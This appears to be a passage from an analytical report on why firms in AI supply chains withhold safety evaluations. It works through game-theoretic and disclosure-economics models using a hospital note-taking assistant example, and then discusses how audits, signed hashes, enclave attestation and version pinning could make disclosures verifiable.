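So far, one evaluation has been enough. Suppose instead that the hospital will buy only if it sees an evaluation of the base model, which the developer must supply, as well as one of the tuned assistant. Revenue then rises by 10 if both evaluations are disclosed and doesn't rise if only one is. Disclosure still costs each firm 3.

| | Fine-tuner discloses | Fine-tuner stays silent |
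|---|---|---|
| Developer discloses | 1, 3 | −3, 0 |
| Developer stays silent | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

There are again two equilibria in which neither firm randomizes, but now both firms disclose in one and neither does in the other. Disclosures have become strategic complements, so each firm's disclosure makes the other's more likely. Both firms prefer the equilibrium with disclosure, and neither can gain by leaving the work to its partner. If neither discloses, the problem is a coordination failure, because each firm fears paying 3 for a document that is useless alone. The developer should disclose only if it thinks the fine-tuner is at least 75% likely to do so, since at that probability its expected benefit, 4 × 0.75, equals its cost. The fine-tuner's threshold is 50%.

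The firms lack assurance here. A subsidy would remove the developer's risk only if it covered the developer's whole cost, but a promise the developer could rely on would cost almost nothing. The host could provide one by refusing to list the assistant until both evaluations had arrived. Chae and colleagues mention platform verification requirements, but as a way to make model cards more reliable. Assurance would not be enough if the developer's cost were 4.5, because it would lose 0.5 even if both firms disclosed. The fine-tuner would then also have to pay the developer.

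Comparing how much revenue a first and a second disclosure add shows which game the firms are in. If the second adds less than the first, disclosures are substitutes and a firm may be tempted to free-ride, whereas if it adds more, they are complements. Disclosures can be substitutes for one person involved in a sale and complements for another. A doctor on the hospital's purchasing committee may be satisfied by one good test of missed allergies, whoever ran it, while the hospital's lawyers may not approve the contract without both that test and the developer's account of its training data.

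If only the fine-tuner can test the assistant, there is no game between the two firms. The developer benefits from the result without paying for the test, but it has no result of its own to withhold.

### Signs of free-riding and of other reasons for silence

The first step is to test whether firms benefit from disclosure. If hospitals ignore safety evaluations, the firms have no benefit to free-ride on. Kuehnert and colleagues' interviews with AI vendors and public agencies offer mixed evidence. One vendor had found that sharing more brought better opportunities with state and local governments, but one city official wanted to know only how a product solved the problem, not the technical detail of how it worked. Records of past tenders would be stronger evidence if they showed which bidders supplied evaluations, how the buyers scored them and who won.

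If disclosure does pay, silence still has several possible causes, and each leaves different traces.

| Reason for silence | Sign in the firm's conduct | What should end the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | It refers buyers to a partner's document, but publishes tests of products it sells alone | Proof that no partner will publish |
| Too small a share of the revenue | It publishes for products that earn it more | A contribution to the cost |
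| Inability | It names what is missing and who has it | The missing data or access |
| Secrecy | It gives scores but hides its methods, or shows results only in private | A confidential channel to the buyer |
| Fear of liability | It publishes good results and omits failures from the same tests | Legal protection for what it reports |
| Coordination failure | It offers to publish if its partner does | A binding promise from the partner |

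The most informative test is to vary what a firm is told about its partner's plans. A free-rider that is told its partner will certainly publish will stay silent, whereas a firm caught in a coordination failure will publish too. The other four reasons for staying silent depend little on the partner's plans, except that a partner's publication may contain data the firm needed.

A firm's own explanation for not disclosing is weak evidence, so it helps to check what the firm has published. If it has measured something similar, it is hard to believe that it could not produce the missing information. One of the disclosure forms that Kuehnert and colleagues studied reported that users spent 70% to 90% less time writing reports. A vendor that can time its users can probably also count some of its product's mistakes. Likewise, a large developer that publishes tests of its model's capabilities but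 not of its risks is unlikely to be short of staff or computing power. Neither case establishes free-riding, because firms also have a commercial reason to publish the numbers that help sell the product.

Some vendors used the forms to mark the limits of their responsibility, writing that performance depended on the customer's data or use of the product. This is often true, but a free-rider would write the same thing. Asking for evidence about the part of performance that the vendor does control tests whether it is free-riding. For the note-taking assistant, that evidence might be the rate of missed allergies on a fixed set of 300 recorded visits. If the fine-tuner answers by pointing to the developer's model card, free-riding becomes more plausible.

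Secrecy and fear of liability are harder to separate from free-riding, because both are part of the disclosure cost. A firm might face a cost of 7, of which testing accounts for 2 and the risk of a lawsuit for 5. Removing one part of the cost at a time can show which part matters. A confidential channel removes most of the worry about competitors but leaves the expense of testing. One official told Kuehnert and colleagues about a vendor that had answered questions, though imperfectly, because it felt safe in the relationship and didn't expect a trap. This is a single anecdote, but the vendor evidently had information and needed to feel safe before sharing it.

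Legal protection could similarly test whether fear of liability keeps firms silent. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours for developers that disclose a risk before they have a fix. These rules shield a firm from some of the consequences of what it reports. If firms in a place with such a rule began to publish their failures while similar firms elsewhere did not, fear of liability would probably explain the earlier silence. The participants also favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping the details for trusted technical bodies, partly because details can help people misuse a model. A developer that withholds a dangerous-capability test from the public but shares it with such a body is probably not free-riding.

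Differences between layers of the supply chain may suggest free-riding, but they are easy to misread. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of model providers ran programmes for reporting flaws in their AI, against 17% of other AI vendors. The vendors further down the chain may be free-riding by leaving this work to the providers. But Piao and colleagues point out that vendors with no reporting channel at all may be young companies that haven't yet built up their security work. Comparing firms of the same age and size would help separate these explanations. It would also help to check which firms publish an email address for reports, since this is the cheapest possible step and lack of money could hardly explain not taking it.

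A researcher could get better evidence by following a few hundred fine-tuned medical products over time and recording when each fine-tuner, and the developer of its base model, published an evaluation. If fine-tuners tend to free-ride, they should publish less after their developer has published than fine-tuners whose developers have not. If they are stuck in a coordination failure, they should publish more, but they should also publish more if they had been unable to test without the developer's data. The researcher would therefore need to know whether the developer had already shared that data privately. Comparing fine-tuners at a single date would mislead, because careful fine-tuners may choose well-documented base models. The researcher would also need revenue shares, which are usually confidential, although a regulator could demand them and the firms already know their own.

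A single hospital has no such data, but it can make offers. Suppose it asks the fine-tuner for the rate of missed allergies, promises to keep the answer confidential, and learns that nobody has run the test. Secrecy and liability are then less likely explanations, though a firm may also avoid testing to have nothing to disclose. The hospital then obtains a written statement from the developer that it will never test the assistant. If the fine-tuner now runs the test at its own expense, it had been free-riding or hoping to. If it runs the test only once the hospital contributes $20,000, its share of the revenue was too small. If it had the results all along and still refuses every offer, the results may be bad. In that case, help with the costs won't change the fine-tuner's decision, which will depend on how hospitals interpret its silence.

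## Testing whether verifiable disclosure ends the free-riding

A hospital that receives no safety evidence may assume that the product is average or that the seller is hiding something. If hospitals suspect silent sellers, a firm with good results loses money by keeping them private. Economists have shown that when disclosures are verifiable, meaning that firms can withhold evidence but not falsify it, this suspicion can be enough to make firms disclose nearly every result. It might also end free-riding, because a firm that loses sales by staying silent has less reason to wait for a partner to publish.

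### How suspicion forces firms to disclose

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling. Suppose the note-taking assistant has a safety level somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. Hospitals pay a price equal to the safety level they expect. A single seller knows the true level and can prove it at no cost.

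If sellers never disclosed, hospitals would expect a safety of 0.5 and pay 0.5. Any seller with a safer product would then gain by proving it. Once all sellers above 0.5 disclose, hospitals know that a silent seller's product is below 0.5, and they pay only 0.25 for it. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by disclosing, which lowers the price of a silent seller's product to 0.125. This continues until only a seller with a safety of 0 has nothing to gain.

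Each step relies on the price responding to a small change in what hospitals believe. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, show that unraveling can fail when buyers have only a few options. In an example adapted from the paper, a hospital signs a contract at a fixed price only if it expects a safety of at least 0.75, and sellers may make vague statements as long as they are true. If every seller above 0.5 states only that its product is above 0.5, the average safety of those products is 0.75, so the hospital signs. Sellers between 0.5 and 0.75 win contracts that they would have lost by giving an exact figure, and sellers above 0.75 gain nothing by being more precise.

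Full disclosure is an equilibrium in this example too, so the theory doesn't determine which outcome to expect. But the vague equilibrium looks a lot like a system card that truthfully reports that a product met the company's safety standard but leaves out the score. A hospital that wants unraveling to work should therefore ask for the score and treat a refusal as silence.

### What a disclosure cost changes

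Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosing. Call it c, and let t be the disclosure threshold, the level of safety above which a seller chooses to disclose. Hospitals know that silent products lie between 0 and t, so they pay t/2 for them. A seller exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns it t − c, and staying silent, which earns it t/2:

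t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If disclosure costs 0.1, sellers above 0.2 disclose, and the rest stay silent and sell at a price of 0.1. If it costs 0.5 or more, no seller discloses.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, prove that costly disclosure does not always leave some sellers silent. Unraveling stops at the point where the gap between a product's safety and the average safety of everything below it no longer covers the cost. When all safety levels between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the gap for a product with safety t is t/2, which shrinks towards zero as t falls. If some products are disastrously bad, the average below any given product may stay far beneath it, and the gap may exceed the cost at every safety level. A hospital that thinks a silent vendor's product might occasionally invent a lethal dose would put this kind of pressure to disclose on every vendor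 whose product does not.

Bertomeu and colleagues also allow the cost to differ between firms in ways that buyers can't observe. A hospital then can't tell whether a silent firm has poor results or a cautious legal department, and a firm with low costs may publish a result that others would hide. When they fitted this model to company managers' earnings forecasts, they found a substantial amount of bad news, which a model with one fixed cost would rule out. The thresholds calculated here are therefore sharper than any a researcher would find in real disclosures.

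In a supply chain, the firm that pays for disclosure keeps only part of the extra revenue. A firm with revenue share s compares its cost with s × (t − t/2), so its threshold is

t = 2c/s

The table applies this formula to a cost of 0.1. In each row, only the firm named has the evidence and can disclose it.

| Who can disclose | Revenue share | Disclosure threshold | Price of a silent product |
|---|---|---|---|
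| Developer and fine-tuner merged into one firm | 100% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuner | 60% | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Developer | 40% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A merged firm would disclose a safety level of 0.3, but the fine-tuner would not, because 40% of the benefit would go to the developer. A host that receives 20% or less of the benefit would never disclose, even if its product were perfect. The obstacle here is the size of each firm's share rather than free-riding, and making the evidence verifiable doesn't increase that share.

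### When both firms hold the same evidence

Now suppose that the developer and the fine-tuner both hold the result of one test of the assistant, and either can publish it at a cost of 0.1. Suppose also that they have settled which of them will pay when both would be willing to. The result can then stay unpublished only if it is below the fine-tuner's threshold of 1/3, where neither firm would pay. Above 1/3, the fine-tuner would rather pay than let the product sell for 1/6, the price when neither firm publishes.

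The developer is harder to persuade. Its 40% share of the increase in price covers the cost only when

0.4 × (x − 1/6) > 0.1

where x is the assistant's safety. This requires x to be above 5/12, or about 0.42. Between 1/3 and 5/12, only the fine-tuner is willing to pay, so it discloses and the developer benefits for free. Above 5/12, either firm would pay rather than let silence stand, and so each has a reason to wait for the other.

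At a safety of 0.8, for example, the developer earns 0.22 if it discloses, 0.32 if the fine-tuner does, and about 0.07 if neither does. The fine-tuner earns 0.38, 0.48 and 0.10 in the same three cases. This is the same game as in the earlier payoff table for the two firms. Because hospitals are suspicious, both firms earn less when neither discloses, but that doesn't determine which of them should disclose.

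If the firms never agree on who pays for disclosure, hospitals become less suspicious of undisclosed products. Suppose that whenever both firms would be willing to pay, they play the equilibrium in which each discloses with a certain probability. Some good products then go undisclosed because each firm was waiting for the other. Hospitals take this into account, and the price of an undisclosed product rises from 0.17 to about 0.33. Firms with mediocre products then have more reason not to disclose, and the fine-tuner's threshold for disclosure rises from 0.33 to about 0.50. About 60% of products go undisclosed, compared with 33% when the firms have agreed on who pays. Even a perfectly safe assistant has a 9% chance of reaching hospitals without its test result.

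Verifiability helps because it limits how long a firm can stay silent and gives both firms something to lose. But in this example, most of the benefit depends on the firms also agreeing who will pay.

### Who gains from the disclosure

So far, disclosure has only moved money from sellers of less safe products to sellers of safer ones, and sellers as a group lose what they spend on disclosing. Hospitals pay exactly what they expect a product to be worth, so they break even on average whether or not firms disclose, and the average price is 0.5 either way. A merged firm with a disclosure cost of 0.1 discloses 80% of the time, which leaves it with 0.42 on average after costs. It would keep the full 0.5 if it could commit to never disclosing.

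Disclosure benefits anyone else when it changes what buyers choose or how much work firms do on safety. Suppose the hospital already has a transcription service worth 0.3 to it. Without knowing how safe the assistant is, the hospital would always switch to it, including in the 30% of cases where the assistant is worse. Disclosure would spare the hospital an average loss of 0.15 in those cases, or 0.045 overall, which is less than half the 0.1 it costs to disclose each product. The comparison leaves out harm to patients, which could easily reverse it, but it shows why a duty to disclose should focus on information that would change a decision.

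The effect on safety work could be larger. A fine-tuner that discloses and keeps 60% of revenue earns an extra 0.06 by raising its product's safety by 0.1. If it doesn't disclose, it earns nothing extra from the same improvement, because hospitals can't see it.

No published model of an AI supply chain appears to treat disclosure as a choice, so the effect of verifiable disclosure in these supply chains has not been established. In Tsoy's model of safety investment, the provider is not liable for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation. A provider in that position would lose little by hiding a bad result.

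*Three Ceilings* (2026), which studies markets for expert services that rely on AI models, draws on earlier economic theory to argue that disclosure can't fully separate good sellers from bad ones when it costs both the same, and that competition weakens disclosure further. The 2c threshold is an example of incomplete separation. Hospitals can tell apart the products above 0.2 but not those below it, which range from slightly disappointing assistants to dangerous ones.

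### When each firm has its own evidence

Suppose instead that the developer has tested the base model for invented facts and the fine-tuner has counted missed allergies. A hospital would learn something from each result even if it already had the other. Kartik and colleagues built their model for this situation, though with courts, consumers and legislators in mind rather than AI.

In their model, the truth is one of two states. Here, those could be that the assistant is safe enough for the hospital or that it isn't. Each firm has some probability of holding evidence, and given the true state, the firms' evidence is independent. A firm with evidence can show it or pretend to have none, and a firm without evidence can't prove it has none. Each firm's payoff rises in step with the probability that the hospital assigns to the assistant being safe.

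A firm that discloses pays c, as before, but c can now be negative, which represents a net concealment cost. A concealment cost is what a firm loses by staying silent about evidence it holds. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Firms usually face both disclosure and concealment costs, and the model depends on which is larger.

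With only one firm, the threshold is easy to calculate. Describe the firm's evidence by the probability of safety that it would justify on its own, and suppose that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The hospital starts with a belief of 1/2, and the firm has evidence with probability 1/2. A silent firm either has no evidence, in which case the hospital's belief should stay at 1/2, or is hiding a result below t, in which case the belief should be t/2 on average. Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities gives

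belief after silence = (1 + t²) / (2 × (1 + t))

A firm at the threshold is indifferent when this belief equals t − c. Solving for t gives

t = √(2 + c²) − 1 + c

The table shows the result for three costs. The last column gives the threshold when there is a second, identical firm, in the equilibrium where both firms use the same threshold.

| Net cost c | Threshold with one firm | Hospital's belief after silence | Threshold with two firms |
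|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (disclosing is costly) | 0.518 | 0.418 | 0.531 |
| 0 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| −0.1 (concealing is costly) | 0.318 | 0.418 | 0.306 |

Even when disclosure is free, the firm hides any result below 0.414. Unraveling fails because the firm might really have no evidence, so hospitals can't be sure that a silent firm is hiding a bad result. If hospitals thought the firm had a 90% chance of holding evidence, the threshold would fall to 0.24. The vendors who told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not answer questions about their base models may well have been truthful, but each truthful answer of this kind makes it easier to believe a vendor who is lying. A hospital can make it harder for a firm to hide results by finding out which tests the firm has run, even before learning the results.

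### Why a second firm changes the first firm's decision

The effect of a second firm depends on a disagreement between the first firm and the hospital. Suppose disclosure costs 0.1 and a developer is exactly at the threshold for disclosing. Its evidence justifies a belief of 0.518, but the hospital will believe 0.418 if the developer stays silent. The developer expects any evidence from the fine-tuner to move the hospital closer to the truth, which, as far as the developer knows, is better than the hospital thinks. Silence therefore harms the developer less than it would without the fine-tuner, so its threshold rises and it discloses less. Kartik and colleagues prove that disclosures are strategic substitutes whenever disclosing costs more than staying silent.

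When concealing is costlier, the disagreement is reversed. The developer at the threshold has evidence that justifies a belief of only 0.318, while its silence would leave the hospital's belief at 0.418, so it expects the fine-tuner's evidence to lower the hospital's belief. This makes silence less attractive and lowers the developer's threshold, so disclosures are strategic complements. At a cost of zero, the developer and the hospital agree at the threshold. The developer then has no reason to expect the fine-tuner's evidence to move the hospital's belief either way, and each firm behaves as if the other did not exist.

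If the fine-tuner were certain to reveal the whole truth, the developer's disclosure could not change what the hospital believed in the end. The developer would therefore always choose whichever was less expensive, disclosing or concealing.

The shifts in the table are small, little more than 0.01 in either direction. A hospital in this example would still learn much more from two firms than from one. The direction of the effect is a general result, but its size depends on the costs and how much the firms know.

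Revenue shares matter here too, because a firm's cost relative to what it has at stake is the cost divided by its share. With a disclosure cost of 0.1 and no second firm, the threshold is 0.59 for a fine-tuner with 60% of the revenue and 0.69 for a developer with 40%. With a concealment cost of 0.1, the order reverses, to 0.26 for the fine-tuner and 0.19 for the developer. A fixed penalty for silence therefore has more effect on the firm with less revenue to protect. This is encouraging for supply chains, where a developer with a small share of a product's revenue has the weakest commercial reason to disclose.

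The interaction remains when firms publish in sequence. A developer that publishes first and expects the fine-tuner to be well informed discloses less if disclosure is costly and more if concealment is costly.

These results change if the firms share the same evidence, as in the earlier example. Suppose disclosure is free and there is one test result, which each firm separately has a 50% chance of having seen. The chance that at least one has seen it is 75%, so silence from both is more suspicious than silence from a lone firm would be, and the threshold falls from 0.414 to 1/3. When disclosure is free, therefore, adding a second firm makes the first disclose more if they may hold the same evidence, but has no effect if their evidence is independent.

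### How this differs from free-riding

Kartik and colleagues say explicitly that their mechanism is not free-riding. They point out that disclosures remain substitutes even when the two senders want opposite outcomes and so would not free-ride on each other's evidence, as when a vendor wants the hospital to buy and its rival wants it to refuse. Their result for concealment costs also goes against free-riding, since each firm discloses more when the other does.

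This complicates the earlier test, in which a firm is told that its partner will certainly publish. A free-rider would stay silent, but so might a firm with its own evidence and a high disclosure cost, because it expects the partner's results to make its silence less damaging. Telling the firm instead that a critic or competitor is about to publish an independent test could separate the two explanations. A free-rider has no reason to expect a critic to do its work, so this news should not make it less willing to disclose. In the model, however, any additional source of information makes a firm with a disclosure cost less willing to disclose, whatever the source's motives.

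The remedies also differ. A firm that free-rides on a shared test may start paying for it once it knows that nobody else will. If the firms hold separate evidence, the hospital needs both results, so choosing only one firm to publish would lose the other's information. Reducing the net cost of disclosure to zero, or making concealment cost more than disclosure, eliminates the discouraging effect.

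Partial reductions in disclosure cost are less reliable. Kartik and colleagues construct an example with two opposed senders, each of which has an 80% chance of holding evidence and incurs a cost of 0.36 if it discloses. The decision maker's average loss, measured as the squared distance between its estimate and the truth, is 0.1864 in the better outcome with one sender alone and 0.19 with both. Adding the second sender makes the decision maker slightly worse off because each sender then reveals only its strongest evidence and hides a moderately favourable result that a single sender would have shown.

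In the same example, raising the cost to 0.38 allows an equilibrium in which the loss returns to 0.1864. Lowering the cost from 0.38 to 0.36 could therefore do harm, although with only one sender a lower cost always helps if we compare the best outcomes at each cost. They add that a second sender can cause similar harm when both senders want the same thing, as is usual in a supply chain.

In the example, a loss of only about 2% required a cost equal to more than a third of the range of beliefs. This is a reason to check how a small subsidy affects every firm in the chain, but not to expect subsidies to fail.

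### How buyers read silence in experiments

All these thresholds assume that hospitals interpret a firm's silence correctly, which depends on how often firms with good products disclose. Gan and Li (2024), in *Robust Pricing for Quality Disclosure*, study a platform that charges a producer for showing its evidence to buyers, much as a host might charge for a verified badge. In their simplest example, a product is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Buyers should value a silent product at 1/2 if good producers never disclose, 1/3 if they disclose half the time, and 0 if they always disclose.

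Now suppose the platform charges 0.6. A good producer that discloses is left with 0.4, which is less than it would get by staying silent when nobody discloses, but more than it would get by staying silent when all the other good producers disclose. Both situations are therefore equilibria. Fine-tuners in a catalogue where nobody publishes results could keep withholding theirs, even at a price they would pay if publication were already normal.

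Real buyers may also draw the wrong conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game for cash. A sender chose whether to reveal private information, and a receiver then had to act. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done. The senders seem to have understood this, since their stated beliefs about receivers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

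Credulous buyers raise the disclosure threshold. Suppose a fraction n of hospitals treat a silent product as average and value it at 0.5, while the others value it correctly at t/2, and the price is the average across all hospitals. A lone seller's threshold becomes

t = (2c + n) / (1 + n)

If a quarter of hospitals are credulous and disclosure costs 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.36. For a fine-tuner with 60% of the revenue, it rises from 0.33 to 0.47, and for a developer with 40%, from 0.5 to 0.6. Even if disclosure were free, the threshold would be 0.2 rather than 0. Safety officers and lawyers may make a hospital more suspicious than a volunteer in an experiment. But hospitals rarely buy the same kind of product many times in quick succession, so they get little of the feedback that helped the receivers learn. A VoxEU column on this research concludes that policymakers should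 help customers understand what silence means.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on AI products. The researchers recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For every decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, the "lemons", 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

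Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was only partly informative because a third of the lemons also had high accuracy scores. Another group of 30 people, facing nine lemons, saw both accuracy and the quality of each system's data, which together were enough to identify the good system with certainty.

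| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high accuracy label is good | Extra coins per ten decisions with accuracy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 67% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

The gains are relative to groups that saw only names, and the most anyone could earn in ten decisions was 300 coins. Accuracy labels helped people choose better systems when they delegated, but didn't make them delegate more often. The better choices offset almost all the harm from doubling the lemons from three to six. When nine of the ten systems were lemons, the labels still helped people avoid some of them, but no longer raised earnings reliably. Full disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins in that market.

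Wan and colleagues found that developers publish more about their models' capabilities than about the risks, so partial disclosure resembles current practice. The experiment suggests that partial disclosure is useful when most products are decent, but much less so when most are not. A hospital generally won't know which kind of market it is in. Participants without labels didn't learn this well either, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer had been correct. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates hardly improved over time.

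Erlei and colleagues tested how people use information, but not whether they punish a seller for withholding it. The researchers decided what every system in a market would disclose, so a missing data-quality score revealed nothing about that system. Jin and colleagues provide more direct evidence on nondisclosure. An experiment combining the two approaches, in which sellers of AI systems chose what to reveal to buyers, would test unraveling better than either study.

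The most surprising result was that the group with full disclosure delegated only 57.7% of its decisions, even though members could see exactly which system was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this. The stakes were small and most participants had little familiarity with the tasks, so the exact figure probably wouldn't carry over to a hospital's purchasing committee.

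If some buyers don't act on good evidence, though, firms have less reason to provide it. Suppose half of hospitals ignore safety disclosures and pay the same price regardless, while the other half interpret both disclosure and silence correctly. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the fine-tuner's threshold doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. The developer's rises from 0.5 to 1, so the developer would never profit from disclosing, however safe the assistant was.

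## Making a disclosure checkable along the chain

Every disclosure threshold calculated so far assumes that a firm can withhold a result but not falsify it. A system card meets that standard only if four things are true:

1. The firm ran the test as the card describes.
2. It ran the test on the model that the card names.
3. It reported all the relevant results.
4. The model that buyers use is the one the firm tested.

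Suppose the fine-tuner reports that its note-taking assistant missed 4% of allergies. The fine-tuner may have counted correctly but tested an earlier version of the model, or published only the best of several test runs. The host may also have switched to a cheaper model since the test.

### Running the test as described

Repeating a test is the most direct way to check its result, but an outsider needs the test's materials as well as the model. The fine-tuner can't publish recordings of patients' visits, so it would need an outside evaluator who could keep the recordings confidential.

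How much an outside evaluation proves depends on what the evaluator can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for leading AI companies. It also gives cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level of assurance | Duration | Rough cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
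| Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs, problems in areas not sampled |
| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Small hidden runs, selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion |

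By January 2026, evaluators had completed early audits at the limited level, while the very high level appeared infeasible. A small evaluator could check the note-taking assistant for much less than these sums, because it would examine one product rather than a whole company. But a cheap audit of the assistant would have the same weakness as one of a large developer. Auditors at the limited level accept most of what a company tells them without checking it, so they could run the allergy test correctly on a model that no hospital will ever use.

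### Identifying the tested model

A hash identifies a model much more precisely than a product name, because a company can change the model and keep the name. A hash is a short string of characters that anyone with the model file can compute using a published formula. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible.

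A developer can put its test results and a hash of the model's weights in one statement and sign it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the developer made the statement and that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't prove that the developer ran the test or obtained that score. It does stop the developer from later claiming that the score belonged to another version, which makes a false claim easier to expose.

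Few developers are this specific. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. One researcher scored each company on up to 29 questions, using only public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and a second checked the evidence behind the scores. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested in a form that customers could request, and it received only partial credit. Some of the dangerous-capability scores in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

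OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is long and detailed, but it doesn't specify which dated version of the model produced its results. It lists results under "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", whereas customers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07".

### Linking the test to the model in secure hardware

An outside evaluator usually has to see either the model or a description of it, and the developer may not want to hand over its weights. The evaluator may be equally unwilling to reveal its questions, since a developer could train the model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address both concerns with an enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. Their method works as follows:

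1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and data.
2. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model for that enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test. Neither can see what the other has sent.
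4. The enclave computes hashes of the model, code and data, runs the test, and signs an attestation linking the hashes to the score. This goes into a public log.
5. When a customer uses the model, a new enclave loads it, compares its hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the tested model and its score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves with a small Llama model and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments). The same number of ordinary processor cores cost $2.61 without an enclave, and a graphics processor (GPU) cost $0.12. The enclave was 2.2 times as expensive as ordinary processors and 48 times as expensive as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give an overhead figure of 21.7, which compares ordinary processors with the GPU and leaves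 out the cost of the enclave.

The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU, at 1.84 tokens a second against 202, mostly because the prototype couldn't use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

Suppose the allergy test uses 300 recorded visits of 5,000 tokens each. At the prototype's rates, the test would cost $87 and take more than nine days, compared with less than $2 and about two hours on the GPU. The prototype is tolerable for a test but impractical for serving customers, because a single visit would take 45 minutes.

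The method also requires everyone to trust Amazon, which makes the secure hardware. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Running the test on several companies' hardware would let a hospital choose which attestation to trust, but it would also create more places from which the model or the recordings could leak.

An attestation can also be accurate but easy to over-interpret. The prototype had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely. They suggest that a developer could rely on the compressed model's audit when serving the full model, since an enclave can attest that the compressed model came from the full one. But that attestation doesn't show that the two behave alike, and the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge benchmark, against 58.9% for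 the full model.

### Reporting all the relevant results

The economists' definition allows a firm to withhold a disclosure altogether, but not to present a misleading selection of results as the assistant's performance. A firm can mislead in this way even if every number it publishes is genuine.

Suppose the assistant really misses 4% of allergies, and the fine-tuner tests it on five sets of 300 visits, each visit mentioning one allergy. It should miss about 12 in a typical set but, by chance, only about eight on average in the best of the five, or 2.7%. The fine-tuner could publish that set with a signed hash and an enclave's attestation, and every signature would be valid.

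Proving that the other four tests never happened is much harder than proving that one did, because an unrecorded test leaves nothing to sign. The fine-tuner can copy its model to any suitable computer, so ruling out a secret test would require complete records from every computer it could have used.

Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, or tracking a company's use of computing power to look for undisclosed activity. This can reveal a large training run, which occupies many machines. It is much less useful for finding a test of 300 visits, which would take two hours on a GPU that rents for 89 cents an hour.

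An auditor can partly solve this problem by choosing the 300 recordings and keeping them secret, so that the fine-tuner can't run the test privately and then decide whether to make it official. The auditor can also report how many times it ran the test. Together, these steps would prove that the fine-tuner had reported every result on those recordings, though not every result it had ever obtained. The auditor would need to ask for the allergy score specifically, because the enclave releases only one overall result and a good average could hide a serious weakness.

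For tests outside the auditor's control, the evidence has to come from people and documents. Brundage and colleagues recommend random checks of logs, comparisons of public and private documents, and protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. They also say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. These measures make concealment riskier, but a small company where only two people know about a bad result could still hide it.

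### Serving the tested model

None of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one that had been evaluated for safety. The model label returned with an answer is only the company's assertion. Even if the label gives an exact version, no public information confirms that the weights, standing instructions and safety filters match those in the evaluation.

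The model behind a label can change. DeepSeek kept the label "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while putting ten documented releases behind it. Only five of the nine companies documented a fixed version that customers could select, and only two published a central list showing which versions their general labels referred to.

Hosts can introduce further differences. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default. Hosts can also run a model at lower numerical precision, which saves money but can change its answers. Together AI discloses the precision it uses for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, while the other six hosts gave no comparable information about the models they served.

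The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, which Abraham and Bucknall take as proof that a name can be bound to a fixed model. They say an evaluator could use the hash to verify that the deployed model is identical to the tested one. That seems too generous if the host merely reports the hash, since it could report the tested model's hash while running a different model. The hash would be stronger evidence if secure hardware signed it while the model was running.

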